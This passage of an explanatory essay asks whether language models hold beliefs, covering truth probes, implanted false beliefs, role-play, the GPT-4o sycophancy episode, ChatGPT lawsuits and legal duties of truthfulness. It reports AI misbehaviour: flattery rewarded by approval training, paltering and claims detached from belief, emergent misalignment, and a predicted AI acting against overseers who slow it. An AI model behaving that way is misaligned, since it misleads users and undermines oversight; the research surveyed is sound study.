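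Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, go further in *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They predict that a sufficiently powerful AI will have deep mechanisms that "form a unified picture" of the world. Their example is an AI trained to believe that the Earth is flat. This training might work on a weak system. But the Earth's roundness also shows in how ships disappear over the horizon, in the lengths of shadows and in the orbits of the planets. An AI that was good at noticing inconsistencies would keep finding evidence against the false belief, and its trainers couldn't hide all of that evidence without crippling the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a mind with one such false belief is possible in principle, but they doubt that anyone could build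 one with present methods.

This is a reasonable expectation about facts that are connected to many others, such as the shape of the Earth. The theorems don't establish it, because an agent needs accurate information only about what affects whether it reaches its goals. It could predict very well how every door in a building behaves and still be wrong about who owns the building, if the owner never affected the agent's success.

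Yudkowsky and Soares also expect capable AIs to have machinery for tracking resources and spotting obstacles. They argue that if an AI can notice that a delivery network would run better without a certain middleman, it can notice that its human overseers are slowing it down. That seems right, but the theorems don't support their further prediction that a smart enough AI will act on what it notices, whatever aversions its trainers gave it, because in Richens and colleagues' framework someone other than the AI supplies the goal each time. A robot needs the same information to get through a door whether its goal is to rob the house or to put out a fire in it.

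Whether this information amounts to belief depends on the account of belief. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's way of choosing actions contains a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no "deeper epistemological claims" about what it knows. In principle, a table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, although no entry would represent the stiffness of the door.

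Nobody could build such a table for an agent that was competent at every goal. Even the artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 state-action pairs. A single subgoal can name any set of these pairs, which makes about 10³⁰ possible sets, and chaining subgoals together adds more possibilities. A machine of realistic size has to generate its choices from something far more compact. Functional beliefs are the obvious candidate, but that is an inference from the size of the table, not part of the proof.

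None of this would trouble Searle, who granted that machines without conscious beliefs could do almost anything, and Nayebi makes no claim about consciousness.

Richens and colleagues conclude that the world model must be somewhere in the agent's internal activity, because the agent's choices depend on that activity. Their procedure uses only the choices, so it can't reveal where the world model is or what form it takes. To learn whether a language model represents some statements as true and others as false, researchers have to look inside it.

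## Experiments on whether language models represent truth

Saba's truth premise is that language models cannot tell what is true from what is not. Researchers can test this more directly than they can test a person's beliefs, because they can record every number a model computes as it processes a sentence, change some of those numbers, and run the model again. If the numbers differ systematically between true and false sentences, and the model's answers depend on that difference, the premise is wrong at least about those sentences.

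Saba doubted that models could learn the difference, since their training text has no labels and training rewards only good predictions. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein argue that this kind of reasoning confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. They point out that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth about many things because it helps them do so.

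In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues showed one way a language model can come to represent truth. They trained a very small model on text in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true ones, and false statements alongside other false ones. The model quickly memorised individual facts. Much later, it began to separate true statements from false ones internally, and its predictions improved. Real text probably has some of this pattern. Someone who writes that vaccines contain microchips is likely to get the next fact about vaccines wrong too, so a model that represents the first statement as false can better predict the second.

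### How a probe works

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and recalculates them in a series of steps called layers. The activations at the end of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a sentence, such as whether it is true, from these numbers. The probe receives only the activations, not the sentence itself, like someone guessing from a brain scan whether a person agrees with what she is hearing.

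In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes on the LLaMA-2 family of models. The simplest method in Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, goes like this:

1. Write many short statements whose truth is beyond dispute, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada".
2. Give each one to the model and record the activations at the closing full stop, in one chosen layer.
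3. Average the activations for the true statements, do the same for the false ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a *truth direction*.
4. Score new statements by how far their activations lie along that direction.

Suppose a model had only two activations instead of thousands. If the true statements average (5, 2) and the false ones average (2, 3), the truth direction is (3, −1) and the midpoint between the averages is (3.5, 2.5). A new statement with activations (5, 1) differs from the midpoint by (1.5, −1.5), so its score is 3 × 1.5 + (−1) × (−1.5) = 6. The score is positive, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

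Marks and Tegmark tested their probes on subjects the probes hadn't been trained on, because a probe trained and tested on statements about cities might only have learned something about cities. In the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly classified over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

### The trouble with "not"

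Earlier probes had failed a simpler test, which was to handle negation. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had reported impressive accuracy, but their statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had evidently picked up something that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

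A probe that seems to detect truth may instead be detecting close association between words. The closely associated words "Beijing" and "China" appear in both the true statement "Beijing is in China" and the false statement "Beijing is not in China". Marks and Tegmark found signs of this confusion in their smaller models. In the middle-sized model, true and false statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "*x* is smaller than *y*". In the largest model, they separated in the same direction. Training a probe on statements together with their opposites also helped it to generalise.

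Another possibility is that the truth probes detect plausibility. A model trained to predict text represents which words are likely, and likely statements are often true. But the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance at separating true from false sentences of this kind. The truth probes must therefore also have been detecting something other than likelihood.

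### Changing an activation to test cause

Even a reliable probe might read information that the model never uses. A doctor can tell a patient's age from an X-ray of her hand, but her bones don't affect what she says her age is. Marks and Tegmark tested whether the truth direction affects a model's answers by changing the activations along it.

They gave the model two Spanish translations already marked as true or false, then a third that the model had to mark. For a false translation, they added the truth direction to the activations at the end of the statement, just enough to turn an average false statement into an average true one from the probe's point of view. They then measured *D*, the probability the model gave to answering TRUE minus the probability it gave to answering FALSE. The size of the effect is

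(*D* after the change − *D* for false statements) / (*D* for true statements − *D* for false statements)

If *D* is normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the change raises it from −0.8 to 0.5, the effect is 1.3/1.6, or about 0.81. An effect of 0 means the change did nothing, and 1 means the model treated false statements just like true ones. In the largest model, adding a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations to false statements had an effect of 0.81. Subtracting it from true statements, to make them seem false, had an effect of 0.95.

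Some accurate probes failed this test. In the middle-sized model, a standard statistical method used the city statements to find directions that classified the Spanish translations about as well as the simple averages did. But shifting the activations along those directions had effects of only 0.13 and 0.19.

A direction learned from likely and unlikely text that contained no facts also had an effect of 0.68 on false statements in the largest model, but only 0.27 on true ones. Correct translations are nearly always the likely ones, so likelihood may explain part of the main result. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so they can't distinguish a representation of what is true from one of what people commonly believe.

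### When a state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet before anyone calls it a belief. Each is a matter of degree.

- *Accuracy*: on questions where the model ought to know the answer, the state should mostly be right. Nobody would test this with the future of the economy.
- *Coherence*: the state should respect logic and survive rephrasing. A model that represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup".
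- *Uniformity*: researchers should be able to read the state in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or job applicants.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the state in producing its output. If a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy day, and researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should recommend something worse, such as a newspaper.

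The LLaMA-2 experiments give fair evidence that the model meets Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy and use conditions for simple facts. The evidence on coherence and uniformity is mixed, since the truth direction sometimes changed with the wording. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may fail their conditions, and think it wouldn't be very useful to talk about models' beliefs if they fail.

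A model's failure to meet the uniformity requirement would do little to support Saba's argument, however. Herrmann and Levinstein include the requirement largely because it would help researchers read a model's beliefs about subjects they haven't tested. They accept that a model could track the truth in a more piecemeal way. The baker with her jar of salt needs a mental state that tracks whether the kitchen is empty, but her plan doesn't depend on her brain storing facts about kitchens the same way it stores facts about geography.

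### Teaching a model something false

A belief can be false, so an internal state that counts as a belief should match what the model has learned, even when that is wrong. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* by teaching models falsehoods, such as that cakes are normally baked at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They had a language model write about 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the false claim as true, then trained another model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

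The trained model also reasoned from the claim when Slocum and colleagues asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models did the same in similar tasks for most of the falsehoods the team tried.

The false beliefs were also hard to change. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Models that had only read the claim in their instructions often gave it up, but the trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Encouraging a model to reason for longer made almost no difference, and one model chose 450°F even after noting that 350°F was the common advice.

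Probes trained on ordinary facts mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to pick out implanted falsehoods. These caught most of them but missed the most plausible, such as invented news events from after the model's training data ended. Their success doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims they caught, because the invented documents differed from normal text in other ways, including more words of surprise. But the stricter probes relied partly on features that also respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the models may have held some implanted claims more as suppositions than as beliefs. Chalmers counts these as different attitudes.

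The method worked less well for absurd claims. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. There may be no good answer to what such a model "really" believes. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes one attempt to get the same depth of belief from the prompt alone. Researchers trained a model on documents that were each paired with a fact in the prompt, so that it would later accept new facts given there. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still abandoned the beliefs when repeatedly challenged.

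Probes therefore detect something closer to belief than to knowledge. It depends on the model's training, so whoever controls the training can make it wrong. That is a risk for people who rely on the model, as false sensor readings were for the pilots of the 737 MAX, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks beliefs.

### Does a model playing Darwin believe in the aether?

A chatbot can play a character who holds false beliefs. If its internal picture of the facts changed with every part it played, it would have trouble following a plan in character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black investigated whether this happens in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026). They used 15 characters, ten of them historical figures and the rest typical people of some era. For each, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted. One of Darwin's was that a "luminiferous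 aether" carries light waves.

They measured how far the statements moved on a scale where 0 is the average probe score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also presented a false claim as something the model had said, challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and asked it questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table gives results for Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights.

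| Training | Rise on the truth scale | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| On answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on answers in character, the model said it was the character 98% of the time, but its representation of the facts barely moved. Telling the model to play the part also had little effect on that representation. Deeper character training, which builds a written description of the character into the weights, had more effect. The largest shift, a rise of 0.28, came from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. That figure isn't quite comparable with the others, because it is for statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, whereas the other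 rises are for the characters' old-fashioned beliefs.

The model also represented, to some extent, what each character would think. Among false statements on the same topics, those the character would have accepted scored higher than those he would have rejected. An actor playing Darwin similarly has to remember both that DNA exists and that Darwin had never heard of it. This result is mixed for safety, partly because a model playing a thief in a story will probably still represent accurately how locks work.

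### One patient and sixteen questions

Probes need access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used only models' answers. They tested whether a single hidden number, representing a model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to many different questions about the same case. This is close to the method behind Dennett's intentional stance, but it also measures how well the method works.

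One of Smolin and Wilder's cases is a 70-year-old Black man with no history of high blood pressure, diabetes or heart disease. He is physically active, doesn't smoke and has a body mass index of 24.4. It is unknown whether he has chronic kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder put 16 questions about him to each model separately. Three asked how likely the disease was, one as a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among five ranges. Another asked simply whether to screen him. The other twelve asked for a decision under stated terms, in three forms that should lead to the same answer.

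Suppose a model's degree of belief that he has the disease is 0.15. The table shows how it should then answer those twelve questions.

| Screen if the probability is at least | Points won on a bet if he has the disease (1 lost if not) | Cost of missing the disease, relative to a needless test | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 19 times | Yes |
| 10% | 9 | 9 times | Yes |
| 20% | 4 | 4 times | No |
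| 33.3% | 2 | 2 times | No |

At 9 points, for example, the bet is worth 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.5 points on average, so the model should accept. At 4 points it is worth −0.25, so it should decline. In general, the model should accept a bet that offers *r* points if the probability of winning is above 1/(*r* + 1).

Real answers are noisier than this. Smolin and Wilder therefore assumed that the chance of a "yes" to each question rises smoothly with the hidden number *z*, according to

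log(odds of yes) = *α* + *β* × log(*z* / (1 − *z*))

Each question has its own *α* and *β*. Together they set the belief at which the model switches from no to yes, and *β* also sets how sharply it switches. If the switch happens at a belief of 0.10, a belief of 0.15 gives an 80% chance of yes when *β* is 3. When *β* is 0.5, the chance is only 56%, so the answer reveals little about the belief.

The researchers estimated these values from some patients and tested them on others. For each new patient, they worked out the hidden number from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also worked it out from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood. They tested nine models on 500 patients, 500 positions in Werewolf games (in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf) and 500 social science experiments whose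 results the models had to forecast.

The main measure was *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Predictions scored about 0.8 to 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the most capable models, predictions stayed accurate even for a form of question, or a whole subject, that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting their equations.

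Weaker models were less consistent. Many needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to recommend screening on equivalent terms. This difference nearly disappeared in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra. In the best models, asking for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, so their stated beliefs matched what they did.

Every question included the same patient's details, but that alone doesn't explain why the answers agree, because weaker models were given the same details and answered less consistently. To answer consistently, a model has to work out something like a risk from the man's age and history, then apply it to a bet in one question and a screening decision in another. Using a risk in this way fits the definition of a functional belief well.

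The test has two more important limits. It measures only whether answers are consistent with each other, so a model that was consistently wrong about kidneys would do just as well. Each question also asked for a single decision, whereas Saba was concerned with plans.

A model may not have a belief about a case before it starts to reason about it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Chalmers distinguishes standing beliefs, which a network would store in its weights, from judgements active at a given moment, and a good part of what Smolin and Wilder measured seems to be judgement.

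### What someone else believes

Having a belief about a patient's kidneys is different from working out what his wife believes about them, and language models have done badly at some tasks of the second kind. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) reported that models lack a firm grasp of the principle that a person can only know what is true. The final version of the study, published in a journal in November 2025, covered 24 models and 13,000 questions.

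In one task, a user says "I believe that", followed by a claim, and asks whether she believes it. The correct answer is yes, even if the claim is false. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), newer models were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one. When the question was about what another person, "Mary", believed, accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs. James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If a user who believes that people use only 10% of their brains asks ChatGPT what fraction she believes they use, it explains that the idea is a myth instead of answering.

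When asked whether claims were true, the same models were right about 91% of the time, which counts against reading this result as support for Saba. They treated false beliefs differently because they could usually distinguish false claims from true ones.

Nguyen and Salim reached a similar diagnosis in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (August 2026). They gave the task to ten open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) using 18 different phrases. The models were more accurate with true claims than with false ones by 50 percentage points for "I vaguely remember" and by 28 for "I believe". For "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points less accurate with true claims. One would expect this reversal if the models were checking the claim, since a user who doubts something true needs correcting.

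Nguyen and Salim call this *task confusion*, meaning that the model answers whether the claim is true when it was asked whether the user believes it. They tested the idea by adding one instruction that either required the model to check the facts or told it not to. The table shows accuracy on false claims, averaged over the ten models.

| User's phrase | No added instruction | Must check facts | Must not check facts |
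|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

Most of the failure therefore came from answering the wrong question, although 80% is still a poor score on a task a child could do. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

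### Reflecting on one's own beliefs

Saba also stressed that humans can contemplate what they believe. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) looked for a simple form of this ability. They asked models questions such as "What is the capital of France?" after telling them that the answer was New York. As a model reasoned, they copied its internal states into a separate run of the same model, which began with the words "Sure, I'll tell you about". They then checked whether the resulting text mentioned Paris or New York, and used how often each city came up as a measure of its dominance.

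Google's Gemma 3 model had a median score of 0.45 on questions like this when it was given no false claim. A positive score means the model favoured the true answer. The score fell to −0.22 when the false answer came from an anonymous Reddit post and to −0.40 when it came from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Strengthening one of the two candidate answers inside the models changed their final answer to that candidate in 67% to 85% of attempts.

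Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then showed models examples of these dominance scores and asked them to predict their own. The models' predictions were often well above chance, which suggests that they have some access to their own internal states. But "belief" has a looser meaning here, covering any idea that guides the answer. New York can guide a model's reasoning about France without the model taking New York to be France's capital.

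### What Saba's argument needs

Saba's argument about plans works only if models lack the most basic kind of belief. Its tracking premise is that a system must register that a step has worked, and the experiments give no reason to think that language models can't have states that do this. Some plans also require reasoning about other people's beliefs. The baker has to do this if she wants her rival to blame the shop for the salty cake, though she doesn't have to reflect on her own beliefs. A model that was bad at reasoning about other people's beliefs would be a clumsy deceiver.

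The truth premise is false as a general claim. Models distinguish many simple truths from falsehoods, and changing the internal difference between the two changes the models' answers. A defender of Saba could make the weaker claim that models do this unreliably, or only for well-known facts, which would be harder to refute. Researchers have tested probes mostly on statements nobody disputes, where truth and common opinion coincide.

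Searle would not need to change his position, because none of these experiments bears on whether a model is conscious. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. The predictions about the 70-year-old patient would be just as accurate whatever the sceptic called the hidden number.

A more practical doubt is whether these findings extend to facts that change. The experiments tested fixed facts, such as where Tokyo is and how hot an oven should be, but a plan depends on facts that change as it is carried out, such as whether a password has just worked.

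## Chatbots that mislead people, and what courts ask about knowledge

A chatbot can do harm without following any plan, because people may act on its answers. Saba conceded that gullible users might suffer in this way, but he held that the models "on their own are harmless". On this view, any harm a chatbot does is like the harm done by a misused tool, such as a knife.

But a tool is misused only if someone uses it harmfully or carelessly. A driver who follows a printed map to a bridge that doesn't exist is using the map as intended, and the fault is in the map. Whether a trusting user has been careless depends partly on how much the product encourages trust. The product's maker has a lot of control over this, as OpenAI discovered by accident with ChatGPT in April 2025.

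### The update that made GPT-4o agree with people

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's later, longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the new version as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

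The reason is the reward signals used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI rates each of the model's responses on criteria such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users, and the result of the training depends on how much weight each signal has.

Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest answer points out the flaw and scores 0.8 for quality but only 0.4 for user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If the total is a weighted average of the two scores, the better-rated answer changes with the weight. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its own.)

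| Weight on user approval | Honest answer's total | Flattering answer's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Above a weight of 0.375, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though quality still counts and nobody has asked for flattery. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Changes to the model's memory of past conversations and to its training data may also have contributed. Each change had looked like an improvement when staff tested it separately.

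OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. The model did well on the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it liked it, but a trial that measures whether users are pleased can't show that a model pleases them too much. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later described this as "the wrong call".

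OpenAI said such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but it didn't report that anyone was harmed during those few days. The episode doesn't fit the comparison with a knife well. People were asking the same sorts of questions as the week before, and the answers got worse because the model had changed. If someone had quit a job on the model's advice, that would have been closer to an automation failure than to misuse, since nobody at OpenAI intended the flattery or approved each answer.

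### What the families allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. His parents sued OpenAI that August, accusing it of putting engagement ahead of safety. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him while "drawing him away from his real-life support system" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them (Fortune, 2025). The update can't have contributed to his death, so their case concerns GPT-4o's earlier design.

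OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a court filing in which the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) also says the complaint quoted his chats selectively.

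The filing also contains a legal version of Saba's view. OpenAI listed misuse and "unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use" among the possible causes of the death, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Carrier Management (2025) reported. The two sides disagree about whether ChatGPT was misused, and neither side's argument depends on whether it has beliefs.

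In February 2026, a judge brought together twelve cases, including Raine's, in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers had described eight of them in their request. Five of those eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The litigation was still at an early stage in August, when another judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Neither judge's order decided whether ChatGPT had caused anyone's death.

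Florida sued OpenAI in June, and the attorneys general of eight states followed in October. The eight states accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety and of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable" (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In the same week as their suits, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents several of the plaintiffs, announced a suit over the death of a 15-year-old boy and two by people who say that months of conversation with ChatGPT led to psychosis. It expects these three suits to join the San Francisco cases.

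Some of the other plaintiffs complain about factual errors. A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to put off seeing a doctor until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. If that is what happened, the advice was harmful, even though it is fair to call him "gullible".

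People other than the user can also be at risk. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and then himself. The judge allowed the case to go ahead alongside a related one in a state court, without deciding whether the allegation was true. In another case, a woman accused her ex-boyfriend of using ChatGPT to harass her while it fuelled his delusions about her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked for several weeks. A *Complaint* (2026) that appears to come from the same case accuses OpenAI of designing GPT-4o "to never say no".

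Using a chatbot to write abusive messages is ordinary misuse. If ChatGPT reinforced the delusion behind the messages, that is different, because the man wasn't trying to become deluded. Warning users to be less gullible would do little to protect the woman, who may never have read the conversations.

### Speaking without regard for truth

Saba thought that language models can't tell what is true, and that this was a reason not to fear them. Several philosophers and lawyers start from a similar premise but take it as a reason for concern.

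They draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986). Frankfurt's example is a speaker who praises his country's history on a national holiday because he wants the audience to think of him as a patriot. He doesn't care whether the history is accurate. A liar, by contrast, has to pay attention to the truth to steer people away from it. Frankfurt thought the essence of bullshit was "indifference to how things really are", and he considered bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lying.

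Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater (2024) applied this to chatbots in *ChatGPT is Bullshit*. They objected to calling a chatbot's errors "hallucinations", because a person who hallucinates misperceives something, whereas ChatGPT produces true and false sentences by the same process of prediction. They distinguished "hard" bullshit, in which a speaker tries to mislead people about his aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They considered ChatGPT's output at least soft bullshit. Whether it is also hard bullshit depends on the program having anything like intentions, and they thought a case could be made that it does.

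Soft bullshit is the more useful idea here because it doesn't require the speaker to have a plan or motive. If Hicks, Humphries and Slater are right, a chatbot can mislead people because nothing in it checks sentences against the facts. The missing count at Knight Capital did damage in much the same way.

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the University of Oxford were more concerned with small errors than with dramatic ones. They coined the phrase "careless speech" for answers that sound confident and helpful but contain subtle inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. Nobody will sue because a chatbot told a student that a treaty dates from 1842 when it dates from 1843. But if millions of people get slightly wrong answers and repeat them in essays and articles, the errors may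 considerably damage what a society takes for granted, and no victim will be able to identify the harm. They found that existing European law imposes few duties to tell the truth that would cover such errors, and argued for a new duty on the companies that provide the models.

The extent of the harm from careless speech is hard to establish, partly because, if the theory is right, such harm is hard to see. The theory is more useful as a reason to start measuring the harm than as evidence of how bad it is.

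### Believing one thing and claiming another

One reply is that "indifference" is the wrong name for the defect. Experiments with probes have shown that language models represent many simple truths as true, and OpenAI lists correctness among the things it rewards. A model may therefore have a functional belief about a fact and still produce a sentence that contradicts it, as a shop assistant paid on commission might call a coat waterproof while knowing it isn't.

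Kaiqu Liang, Haimin Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this gap in *Machine Bullshit*. They estimated a model's belief in a statement, *p*, from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question. They also recorded *y*, which is 1 if the model went on to assert the statement to a user and 0 if it didn't. Their Bullshit Index is

1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y* over many statements. If what the model claims follows what it believes, *r* is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. If the two are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the index is 1.

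A hypothetical assistant sells four televisions and has to tell customers whether each has a certain feature. The table shows three ways it might behave, with invented numbers.

| Assistant's belief that the television has the feature | Honest claim | Liar's claim | Bullshitter's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.8 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.2 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.1 | No | Yes | Yes |
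| **Bullshit Index** | **0.01** | **0.01** | **1** |

The liar scores as low as the honest assistant because its claims depend just as closely on its beliefs, but in reverse. This fits Frankfurt's account, but it also means that an assistant with a low score may still be dishonest.

Liang, Hu and colleagues found that training a model on people's ratings made its claims much less dependent on its beliefs. When the model had no information about whether a product had a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it in about a fifth of cases before this training and more than four fifths afterwards. When it had information that the product lacked the feature, such claims rose from about an eighth of cases to about two thirds. The model's beliefs, as measured by multiple-choice questions, shifted much less. Getting a model to reason at length before answering tended to increase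 empty rhetoric and "paltering", the selective use of true statements to give a false impression.

A truth probe may not catch a chatbot that palters, or misleads people with true statements, because every sentence the chatbot produces may be true. If a customer asked about a television's resolution, for example, an assistant could truthfully praise its colours and stand instead.

These results support the view that approval-based training can reward agreement over accuracy, which is also how OpenAI explained its April update. In its first statement, OpenAI called the flattering answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). It is less clear whether GPT-4o knew better, as "disingenuous" implies, because OpenAI published no measurements of what the model represented while flattering people. Liang, Hu and colleagues mostly studied small models in simulated shops.

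The right repair depends on which diagnosis is correct. A chatbot that lacks a fact needs a way to look it up, or should say that it doesn't know. If the chatbot has the information but was trained to please users, looking things up won't help much, and the company has to change what it rewards in training. One way is to ask for a user's rating later, after she has taken the television home and found out what it can do.

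### Risky agents without intentions

Judges rarely have to decide whether a machine believes anything, because much of accident law depends on how people behaved. A builder who drops a brick on a pedestrian may have to pay compensation even if he meant no harm. But some rules depend on a state of mind. In American defamation cases, for instance, courts often have to decide whether a speaker knew that a statement was false. If they looked for that knowledge in a program and found none, a company could avoid liability by using a program to make its statements.

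In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin assumed, much as Saba and Searle would, that AI programs have no intentions. They pointed out that the law already has ways of dealing with such agents. It can treat an agent as intending the foreseeable results of what it does, whatever is going on inside it, or it can hold the people behind the agent to an objective standard, such as reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin argued that nobody should owe less care because they replaced a human agent with an AI one. A bank that replaces its advisers with a chatbot should be as responsible for bad advice as it was before.

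In defamation, this means asking whether the company took reasonable steps to stop its model inventing things about people. A Georgia state court considered that question in *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit from a web link. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link, but then produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon found that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

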